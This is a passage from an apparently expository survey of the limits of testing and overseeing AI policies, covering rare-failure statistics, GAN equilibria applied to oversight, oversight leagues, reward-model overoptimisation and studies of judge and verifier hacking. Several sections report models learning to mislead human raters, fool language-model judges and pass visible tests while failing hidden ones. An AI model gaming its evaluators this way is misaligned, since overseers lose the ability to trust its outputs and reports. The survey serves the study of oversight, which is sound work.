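A tolerance of ε allows rare failures even when the overseer has every possible test. If the policy differs from the reference only on a fraction δ of prompts, no test's average changes by more than δ, so the policy passes whenever δ is at most ε.

The difficulty here is meeting the failure, even if the overseer would recognise it at once. At δ = 0.0001, the chance that 1,000 random trials include at least one failure is

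1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If a policy fails once in 10,000 responses, it takes about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A test of 1,000 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A policy that fails once in 10,000 responses and gives a million responses a day fails about 100 times a day. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses this accumulation of rare failures as part of its case against expecting general guarantees.

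An overseer can use its trials more efficiently by choosing the prompts. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) analyse an overseer that estimates a model's average error in each of m settings, such as different groups of users. If the groups send entirely different prompts, the overseer needs a number of trials proportional to m/ε². If their prompts overlap, it can use one shared set of trials for all the groups. To estimate a group's error, it weights each result by how much more likely the prompt is in that group than in the shared set. About (1 + V) log(m)/ε² trials are then enough, where V measures how poorly the best shared set covers its worst-covered group. With 1,000 groups that each draw evenly from a different half of the same prompts, V is at most 1, so the factor multiplying 1/ε² falls from 1,000 to about 14, ignoring constants.

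This method certifies averages, and Wu and colleagues show that certifying a rule such as "the model always adds correctly" is far harder. In their proof, they hide the errors in a block of consecutive inputs at a random position. Checking whether an input lies in the block takes only two comparisons, so even a small circuit can contain such a flaw. Their theorem implies that, for a model that adds two 32-bit numbers and so has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, two trillion queries are not enough to reliably distinguish a perfect adder from one that fails on about two million inputs.

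Such an adder fails on about one pair in nine trillion, so a user who picks numbers at random will almost certainly never notice. The result matters more when the inputs are not random, such as when an attacker is searching for the flaw. Access to the network does not remove the difficulty in general. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that deciding whether a feed-forward network has a given alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard. This is also a worst-case result, so some networks may still be easy to check.

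Knowing which models are possible can completely change the answer. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the overseer knows that the model computes some parity function, a wrong one has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 random trials. As with the generators known to produce Gaussians, the guarantee comes from ruling out most policies in advance.

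### Limits of perception and of test conditions

Mahran starts from what an evaluator perceives instead of from a list of tests. An overseer that sees only the format divides the four responses to 17 × 24 into two cells, each with one right answer and one wrong one. No verdict of this overseer can track correctness, by the lemma that judgement is bounded by perception. This agrees with the calculation for the format test.

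Mahran works through an example with 20 mathematical solutions, each with either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge that reads only the final answer can't tell apart the two solutions that share an answer. The judge gives a model a solution and asks it to return one that looks the same to the judge. A model that also follows the reasoning and a model that reads only the final answer can give the same replies, and both pass. But a model that misreads 8 as 3 has to give the same reply to two solutions that the judge can tell apart, so it fails on at least one of them if the judge tries both.

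Because of this asymmetry, Mahran's bound is one-sided: a pass sets only a lower limit on what a model can distinguish. A model that confuses two solutions can still pass on both by guessing at random, with probability at most ¼, or at most 4⁻ᵐ if the judge tries each solution m times.

Mahran also shows that adding a monitor lets the group distinguish more inputs exactly when the new monitor separates two inputs that none of the others separates. In the example, adding an observer that reads only the reasoning to the judge that reads only the answer helps a great deal, since together they distinguish all 20 solutions, while adding a second copy of the judge doesn't help.

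Mahran's rule assumes that the evaluator can use every difference it detects. The rater swayed by formatting gives the four responses four different scores, so under this rule it already separates them all and the format test adds nothing. This holds if the overseer can apply any rule to individual scores, such as counting 0.6 and 0.3 as correct and 0.4 and 0.1 as wrong. But if the overseer compares only average scores, adding the format test reduces the largest gap in correctness from 1 to 0. Partition theory therefore gives the limit for an evaluator that can compute anything from what it detects, while a test class also captures limits on what the evaluator can compute.

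The theory leaves out probability in another way. Its guarantee that a judge will detect a shortfall assumes that the judge tries every input, so it doesn't give the number of trials needed to find a rare failure. It also treats perception as exact, although people and neural networks often half notice a difference.

The non-identifiability theorem of Santos-Grueiro assumes that testing covers a finite set of interactions, that policies may respond to signs of testing, and that there are two policies that behave alike in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion, that finite testing cannot tell such policies apart, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to argue that no such pair of policies exists, as is the case for parity functions.

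Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with an agent that must avoid lava while crossing a bridge. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. One agent avoids lava under any conditions. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes risky shortcuts where guardrails are sparse. All three pass, so the test cannot distinguish a robust agent from a fragile one or one pursuing a different aim, and testing on more layouts with guardrails would not help.

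Making the tests resemble actual use does help, and Santos-Grueiro bounds by how much. Let I be the information that the policy's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The probability of any kind of action differs between tests and use by at most √(2I). If I = 0.005, the bound is 10 percentage points. A bound of one in 10,000 requires I to be at most 0.000000005. Even at I = 0, when the policy acts the same way on average in tests as in use, the overseer needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

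## Approximate equilibria and what they leave open

A finished policy stays the same while an overseer tests it, but in adversarial training the policy and the overseer keep changing in response to each other as long as either can do better. Training would settle only at an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Arora and colleagues point out that this is the counterpart of the zero gradient at which ordinary training stops. Any property that holds at every equilibrium therefore holds at the end of adversarial training, if training does settle.

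### Pure and mixed strategies

In the plain version of the GAN game, the discriminator gains its average score on real samples minus its average score on generated ones. The generator loses the same amount, so the game is *zero-sum*. A *pure strategy* is a single definite choice, such as a discriminator with particular parameters.

A zero-sum game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. After a round of rock-paper-scissors, the loser would rather have made a different move, and after a tie, both players would. A *mixed strategy* chooses among pure strategies at random, with fixed probabilities. If both players choose each move a third of the time, every move earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing.

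Arora and colleagues built a toy GAN with the same problem. The real data are three equally spaced points on a circle. The generator can produce only one point, and the discriminator gives high scores near one location of its choice. The discriminator's best reply is to pick a real point far from the generator's. The generator then moves there, the discriminator switches to another real point, and the cycle repeats forever. A mixture of three generators, one for each real point, would stop the cycle.

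John von Neumann's 1928 *minimax theorem* shows that mixed strategies always solve this problem in a zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Every such game has a value V. One player has a mixed strategy that earns at least V on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that concedes at most V on average. These two strategies form an equilibrium. The theorem extends to neural networks if their parameters stay in a closed and bounded range and the payoff varies continuously with them.

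In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as it can. Suppose a policy can take three kinds of shortcut, and the overseer has time to check each answer for only one of them. If the overseer commits to a single check, the policy takes a different shortcut and is never caught. If the overseer commits to choosing the check at random, it catches a third of the shortcuts, even if the overseer reveals the probabilities. By the minimax theorem, a player loses nothing by revealing its best mixed strategy first.

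With pure strategies, the order of play matters. In the usual GAN objective, the generator commits first and the discriminator replies. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) notes that, under mild conditions, such a game always has a best first move, even when it has no pure equilibrium, but that finding this move is NP-hard in general.

An *ε-approximate equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors get one point for a win and lose one for a loss, and both choose rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each. The best change either player can make is to play paper every time, which would gain 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01 points per round, so this is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium.

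### A mixture that beats every discriminator

Theorem 4.2 of Arora and colleagues shows that the GAN game has an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator can only guess. It assumes that, for any single output, some generator in the class produces nearly that output every time. The proof has four steps:

1. Consider an infinite mixture that draws a real sample and then uses the generator that reproduces it. The result can be as close as we like to the real distribution in Wasserstein distance. No discriminator can tell the two apart, because a small change to an input changes its score only slightly.
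2. Draw T generators at random from this mixture. For any one discriminator, the chance that it does better against these T generators than against the whole mixture by more than ε/2 shrinks exponentially with Tε².
3. As in the proof about sample sizes, let a finite net of discriminators stand in for all of them. Leaving out constants, T = p log(p/ε)/ε² generators are then enough to hold every discriminator's gain to ε.
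4. Pair these generators with a discriminator that always outputs ½. Its payoff is the same whatever the generator does, so the generator cannot gain by changing, and no other discriminator gains more than ε.

The sampling step comes from game theory. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young (1994) proved that if the opponent has c pure strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player can get within ε of its best result by choosing uniformly at random from a list of ln(c)/(2ε²) pure strategies. For a million opposing strategies and ε = 0.05, the list has 2,764 entries, slightly fewer than the 2,902 stored outputs that can match a distribution on a million tests, because the player only has to guard against payoffs that are too low, not too high.

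Lipton and Young's theorem applies to either player, so it can also help the overseer. Suppose n is large and it takes a circuit of size C to answer every n-bit yes-or-no question correctly. They show that for any size s up to C/(27n), there is a list of 9s questions on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong. A fixed exam of moderate length can therefore expose every model that is much too small for the task. But a circuit only about n times larger than s can store all the answers, so a perfect score does not show that the model can answer other questions. The theorem also does not give a practical way to write the exam.

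Theorem 4.3 of Arora and colleagues turns the mixture of generators into a single network, which makes the equilibrium pure. The network feeds its random input to all T generators and uses one extra random number to select among them. A small "multi-way selector" divides the range of this number into T equally likely intervals, one for each generator. It adds a large negative number to the final layer of every generator except the selected one, which forces their outputs to zero. The network then adds all the outputs together. The selection fails only when the random number lands very close to a boundary between intervals, and the probability of this can be made as small as we like.

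The combined network has one more layer than the original generators and about p² log(p/ε)/ε² parameters. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.6 quadrillion, ignoring constants. Arora and colleagues also left open whether the convolutional networks used in practice, which have no such selector, have pure equilibria.

The theorem inspired a training method called MIX+GAN, which trains a few generators and discriminators together and learns how often to use each. Arora and colleagues compared Inception Scores on CIFAR-10. The score is high when a classifier recognises the images confidently and they cover many categories, and real images scored 11.24. A mixture of five generators and five discriminators scored 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single GAN of the same type and 7.34 for one with about five times as many parameters. Mixing therefore helped more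 than adding parameters, although five generators are far too few for the theorem to apply.

### When the overseer can no longer object

The equilibrium theorem assumes nothing about the real distribution. Applied to oversight, it implies that for any reference behaviour, the overseer can do no better than guess against some large enough policy. That policy need not match the reference. The mixture in the proof can consist of generators that each produce a single output, in which case it is another stored list. When an overseer can no longer object, we learn only that none of its tests separates the policy from the reference by more than ε.

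A discriminator that always outputs ½ is also useless as a monitor, since it would give the same score to pure noise. The generator stays at this equilibrium because the discriminator can respond to any change the generator makes. If a developer freezes the overseer at this point and continues to train the policy, the overseer's score will not keep the policy where it is.

The same is true when the generator matches the data perfectly. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that, for several standard GAN objectives, a generator that reproduces the data exactly forms an equilibrium with a constant discriminator. They consider this equilibrium of little practical interest because real training uses a finite set of examples, which the matching generator would only repeat.

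### Games without a pure equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar's main result concerns generators that cannot match the data. In one simple case, the real data are numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator can produce any Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most 1, and the discriminator can be any 1-Lipschitz function.

The best generator has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Numbers in the real data are typically further from zero than generated ones, so the discriminator's best reply is to score each number by its size, |x|. The average score is then about 1.60 on real data and 0.80 on generated data. But if the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can raise its average score to 10 by moving its mean to 10, even though almost no number in the real data is that large. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium. No other pair can be one either, because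 in a zero-sum game each player's equilibrium strategy must also be its best strategy when it moves first.

The discriminator had found a real difference, but the generator could exaggerate it without limit. If the real data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, the discriminator's best reply is −|x|, which rewards numbers close to zero. The generator's output is already as close to zero as it can get, so the generator cannot do better by changing, and the game has an equilibrium. Whether a policy that falls short of the reference can exploit a fixed overseer therefore depends on how it falls short.

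Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether ordinary GANs end at an equilibrium by training three standard types on handwritten digits and on faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its score. In all six experiments its score improved quickly while its images got much worse, so these apparently successful GANs had not reached a pure equilibrium, even a local one.

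Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a *proximal equilibrium* as a better description of such results. After the generator moves, the discriminator may adjust, with a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. A very large penalty gives the usual equilibrium, and no penalty gives the Stackelberg version in which the generator moves first. When they repeated the experiment and let the discriminator adjust this way, the images kept their quality. So the generator's good behaviour depended on an overseer that could still respond, as it did in the Gaussian example.

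### Finding an equilibrium by training

Even where an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. In a second version of the circle game, Arora and colleagues let the generator place three points and the discriminator favour three locations. This version has a pure equilibrium, in which both players cover all three real points. But if the generator starts with its points together and the players take turns making their best reply, the three points jump together from one real point to another forever. Real GANs sometimes show a similar failure, known as mode collapse.

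When a network trains on a single fixed loss, each small enough gradient step lowers the loss, so training must eventually slow down. A two-player game may have no quantity that always falls. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) links the lack of such a quantity to the cycling that researchers see in practice. It proves that finding even a local solution, where neither player can gain much by a small step, is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method.

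*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger limit for methods that learn about the game only by querying its payoff and gradient at chosen points. The number of queries these methods need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for moderate precision and with unlimited computation between queries. Minimising a single smooth loss to the same standard takes only about 1/ε² queries. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026), by the same researchers, shows that local solutions remain PPAD-hard to find when the payoff is a quadratic polynomial and each variable appears in at most three terms.

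These are worst-case results, so a particular GAN may still be easy to train. The problem is also much easier when the payoff is concave in the overseer's choices. This holds if the overseer only chooses weights for a fixed list of tests, as in Abbeel and Ng's method for learning from demonstrations. A polynomial number of queries is then enough to find a local solution. An overseer that can invent its own tests may enforce more at equilibrium, but the equilibrium is harder to reach.

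### Equilibria relative to a limited search

Local solutions can be far from true equilibria. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) points out that a better strategy may lie too far from the current one for small gradient steps to reach. Mixed strategies remove this obstacle in principle, because a player can move towards any better strategy, however different, by using it slightly more often. In a finite game with mixed strategies, every local equilibrium is therefore a true one. Networks on a computer form a finite game because the computer stores their parameters with limited precision, but the number of possible networks is enormous.

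Since neither player can search every strategy, Oliehoek and colleagues define a *resource-bounded equilibrium*. Each player gets one chance to look for a better strategy with its search procedure, such as a training run of fixed length, and the pair of strategies is a resource-bounded equilibrium if neither player finds one. If the searches always come within ε of the best possible reply, the pair is also an ε-approximate equilibrium. Without that assumption, a search may have missed a better reply, as Bai and colleagues suspect happens with the discriminators of real GANs. More training can help an overseer that missed a better reply, but not one whose test class contains no suitable test.

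To find such equilibria, Oliehoek and colleagues keep every useful generator and discriminator that training has produced. They compute the best mixture for each side, train new networks against those mixtures, and add any that do better. On artificial data with 9 or 16 clusters, the resulting generators covered every cluster, while ordinary GANs missed some. In one task, the method needed 1,463 parameters in total, compared with 7,653 for the ordinary GAN.

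Oliehoek and colleagues also trained new opponents against the finished solutions. Even small opponents could exploit the ordinary GAN, and making the GANs larger did not reliably help. The mixtures held up against much larger opponents. An overseer could similarly test a finished policy by training new discriminators against it. But Oliehoek and colleagues warn that the worst-case payoff may not improve steadily as the mixtures grow, because a strategy neither side has tried may still do great damage.

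### Average payoffs and multiple equilibria

The payoff in these games is an average, so an approximate equilibrium can hide rare failures, just as a small F-distance can. Randomised checking has a similar weakness. The overseer that checks for one of three shortcuts at random will almost certainly catch a policy that keeps taking shortcuts, since the chance of missing ten in a row is less than 2%. But it misses a single harmful shortcut two times out of three.

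A game may also have many equilibria. Oliehoek and colleagues note that in a finite zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and pairing a player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another gives an equilibrium too. Any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, so such a game has either one or infinitely many. Someone who cares only about the payoff therefore has no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another.

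An overseer does have a reason to care which equilibrium training reaches, because policies with the same payoff can differ in everything the tests leave out. For the overseer that checks only the format of answers to 17 × 24, always writing 408, which is correct, and always writing 418, which is wrong, are both equilibrium policies. Two random draws of the T generators in Theorem 4.2 can also give winning mixtures that share no outputs. The game does not determine which equilibrium is reached, so that depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

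### An evaluator that improves with the agent

*Oversight leagues* are meant to prevent an agent from exploiting a fixed evaluator. The proposal assumes that a sufficiently capable agent can fool any fixed evaluator, and that people cannot improve fast enough to keep up. The agent and an automated evaluator therefore train against each other, as in a GAN, and the evaluator gets extra training to keep it slightly ahead. People supply a fixed set of good examples at the start, and the agent's increasingly subtle attempts to fool the evaluator become the negative examples.

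One objection is that "ahead" may not be well defined. An evaluator could be easy for almost every agent to fool but reject any agent with one particular source code. If an agent with that code can fool a much stronger evaluator, the two evaluators cannot simply be ranked by strength.

A more basic objection is that the process could end in many places, all consistent with the initial examples, and nothing ensures that it ends at the one people want. Suppose the good examples include only products of one-digit numbers. They fit the rule "the product must be correct", but they also fit "one-digit products must be correct, and other answers need only the right last digit". The negative examples may not distinguish between these rules. If the evaluator works like a GAN discriminator, it treats all the agent's answers as negative, so the correct answer 408 counts against the agent as much as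 the wrong answer 418 does.

The proposal's author replied that adversarial pressure might not be enough to make the evaluator match human preferences accurately. GANs are somewhat encouraging because they closely approximate complicated distributions that nobody could specify directly, but their images still contain flaws. The author also did not know whether adversarial training approximates such distributions better than fitting a model to the good examples.

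The evidence from GANs concerns what training usually produces, so it cannot show that a league enforces the intended rule. The author also considered letting the evaluator ask people for more examples. This would address the objection more directly, because if one person answered 408 to 17 × 24, that would rule out 418, which has the right last digit. But the evaluator would then depend again on people knowing the answer.

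## What happens when models are trained against limited judges

Many bad policies can pass a limited set of tests, but training might never reach them. A model that can multiply may keep giving the correct answer, 408, even if its overseer checks only the format. However, training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

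### Why selection favours overrated responses

Suppose a judge's score is a response's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the judge is right on average over all responses. If the judge scores 16 responses and picks the one with the highest score, that score averages about 2.50. Half of that average is error, because quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores. The judge therefore overrates the response it picks by about 1.25 on average. If it picks from 1,000 responses, the average overrating rises to about 2.29.

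Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for Gaussian quality and error. The fraction of an above-average score that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Under this rule, the judge's scores overstate the quality of the selected responses, but selecting by score still helps because true quality keeps rising with the score. Quality starts to fall only if the judge also becomes less reliable as the policy changes. This can easily happen, because a judge learns from responses like the original policy's, and training moves the policy away from them.

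### Overoptimisation of reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. *Overoptimisation* occurs when further training on those scores makes the policy worse at what the scores were meant to measure.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

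The curves follow simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. If the judge picks the best of n responses, the true score changes by

d(α − βd),

and with reinforcement learning it changes by

d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early benefit and β describes how fast it wears off. In the best-of-n case, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

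Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could train against them for longer before getting worse. Policy size mattered little. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the reward model overrated both by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate their judges.

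*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the original study's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

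### Human evaluators

A reward model stands in for people, who can also overrate responses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training increases this overrating in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

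| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval | Wrong responses accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved, and the model's remaining errors misled people far less often.

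These results are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model never received the passage. The policy received only its opening, which was not enough to answer the question in about 87% of cases. When they repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model and different prompts and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose above 70%. With the new model and prompts but without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only this setting and did not run a new study with people.

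Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long text either. They added that cutting off long inputs is common in practice. The disagreement is mainly about how typical such a judge is. A reward model that never receives the passage cannot even roughly check whether an answer is correct, so the guarantee from the section on supervised policies does not cover accuracy. With the passage, the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones much better, and the policy learned to give right ones. Both results fit the theory, but the size of the effect in ordinary training remains uncertain.

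### Judge quality and the capability gap

If training against a limited judge can make a policy worse, the damage might depend on how good the judge is or on how much more capable the policy is than the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training 12 pairings of policy and judge. The policies were small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were school-level math word problems. In each pairing, the judge was a fixed language model that received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and judged whether the solution was right.

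Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any pairing. The judge accepted more of the policy's answers after training than before in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which answered 33% of the problems correctly before training.

| Judge | Chance of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one | Answers accepted before training | After 150 steps | Answers correct after 150 steps |
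| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74.0% | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 75.9% | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 76.2% | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 82.9% | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.2% | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84.4% | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 88.5% | 47% | 58% | 33% |

By the end, the worst judge accepted every answer, though more than nine in ten were wrong. The best judge prevented a decline, but the policy did not improve either. When Wang trained the policies on true correctness, the larger one gained about five points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their feedback. The smaller one made no clear gain even with perfect feedback, so only its declines can be attributed to the judges.

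Two comparisons give evidence against the idea that the size gap between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy learns to fool the judge. In one, the 0.5B policy trained against a judge 6.3 times its size, and the 1.5B policy trained against a judge 4.9 times its size. If a larger gap protects the judge, the first judge's error rate should have risen more slowly. But its rate of accepting wrong answers rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with about 90 steps for the second. Across all 12 pairings, the judge's skill at ranking answers also predicted the eventual damage better than the gap did, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

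Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. So the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the models they oversee, which are the main concern in scalable oversight.

### Exact scores for every response

During training, researchers usually can't know how wrong a judge is about each response. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could. A four-billion-parameter language model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that mattered. Each request had ten features, and there were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score. The researchers then trained the model on scores from worse versions of this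 program and used the exact version to record the true scores.

Each checker's *selection error*, measured before training, is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The true score before training was 0.731. Some runs were repeated.

| What the checker rewarded | Selection error | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact score | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The exact score, with some similar features merged | 3% | 0.844 and 0.806 |
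| The exact score, with 5% of features misread | 4% | 0.821 |
| The exact score, with 15% of features misread | 14% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| The exact score, with 30% of features misread | 31% | 0.641 |
| Citing the features that matter | 13% | 0.692 |
| Citing enough features to determine the decision | 21% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Stating the right decision | 50% | 0.714 |

In the run where the trained model's true score fell to 0.667, the checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough gave it 0.940, so anyone relying on that checker would have thought the model was nearly perfect.

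A checker's scores can be far off on average without harming training. One checker used outdated rules and underrated the trained model by more than 0.3, but the model still reached 0.875 and 0.840 because the checker ranked explanations almost correctly. This training method compares responses to the same prompt, so an error that lowers all their scores equally makes no difference. A language model judge also did well, with a final true score of 0.865. It had a selection error of 9% on the training tasks and tended to underrate explanations.

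Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker *optimistic* if it overrates explanations on average and *pessimistic* if it underrates them. For the same amount of ranking error that reached the training updates, optimistic checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, probably because the policy can learn to exploit an optimistic error, while a pessimistic error mostly loses a useful signal.

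The size of the damage didn't replicate. In the original runs, models trained on the "enough features" checker did about 0.22 worse than models trained on the exact score. With a second implementation, they did between 0.02 and 0.10 worse across ten runs, and the gap was clearly above zero in seven of them. Optimistic checkers again did more damage than pessimistic ones, but the estimate of how much more is too uncertain to rely on.

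### When accepted errors grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training makes this kind of error more common. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check accepts or rejects each response.) They assume that the check accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which we can call *accepted errors*. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In an idealised version of training that takes infinitely small steps, q grows exactly when

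(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the changes to the model's parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, respectively.

The second term is never negative, and it tends to grow with q. Accepted errors earn the full reward, so the more often the model produces them, the more training reinforces them. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses.

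In the simplest case, there are three possible responses, and the model can adjust the probability of each separately. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, where q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so training raises this share only if it is already more than half. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with a well-formatted 408, which is correct, in 60% of cases, a well-formatted 418 in 20%, and a badly formatted number in the rest. Then q is 25%, and training on the format check lowers it. If the model starts with 408 in 30% of cases and 418 in 50%, the same training raises q. This may be why a model that can already multiply keeps answering correctly when its overseer can't multiply.

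A real network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so the first term may be positive, in which case errors can grow even if they start as a small share. The overseer can't detect this from the acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the share of correct responses falls from 40% to 36%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record can reveal whether there are any accepted errors, even if the record includes every response, every verdict and all the model's parameters. Whether a response is actually correct never affects training, so the record would look the same whether all the accepted responses were right or some were wrong. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct responses. Such a guarantee requires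 auditing some of the accepted responses to find out whether they are really correct. When the researchers used such audits to correct a language model's training, accepted errors became rarer and correct responses more common.

### Stronger models and fixed tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models exploited a fixed set of tests less than weaker models did. The benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of tests, which it could run as often as it liked while revising its code. A second, hidden set of tests checked whether features that the first set tested separately also worked together. The specification already required this, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

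All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for more capable models, though even the strongest had one. It also tended to be larger on larger tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap.

The benchmark is compatible with the experiments above, because the agents revised their code without any training of their weights. An agent could also show the gap either because it settled for code that only passes the visible tests or because it tried to build the whole system and failed, which is more likely for a weak model. Still, the result challenges any simple claim that more capable models are harder to oversee. Capability makes it easier for a model to find right responses as well as wrong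 ones that pass. In the three-response case above, a model that usually gets the right answer starts on the safe side of the line.

### Judges that train with the policy

All these judges stayed fixed during training. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* used adversarial distillation to train small student models to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. In this method, the judge is a discriminator that keeps learning. It is trained to score the teacher's response to each prompt above the student's, and the student's reward is the score its own response receives.

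Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show what an unlimited discriminator would learn. Its score for a response y to a prompt x is

log(teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y),

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In their example, the teacher gives one kind of response, A, 80% of the time and another, B, 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. A then scores 2.77 higher than B, and training pushes the student towards A.

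This formula explains why a judge that keeps learning works better than a frozen one. If the discriminator is frozen, A keeps its advantage, and the student gets the highest reward by always giving A. If the discriminator keeps learning, the advantage disappears once the student gives A 80% of the time. If the student overshoots to 90%, B scores 0.81 higher than A, and training pushes the student back toward 80%.

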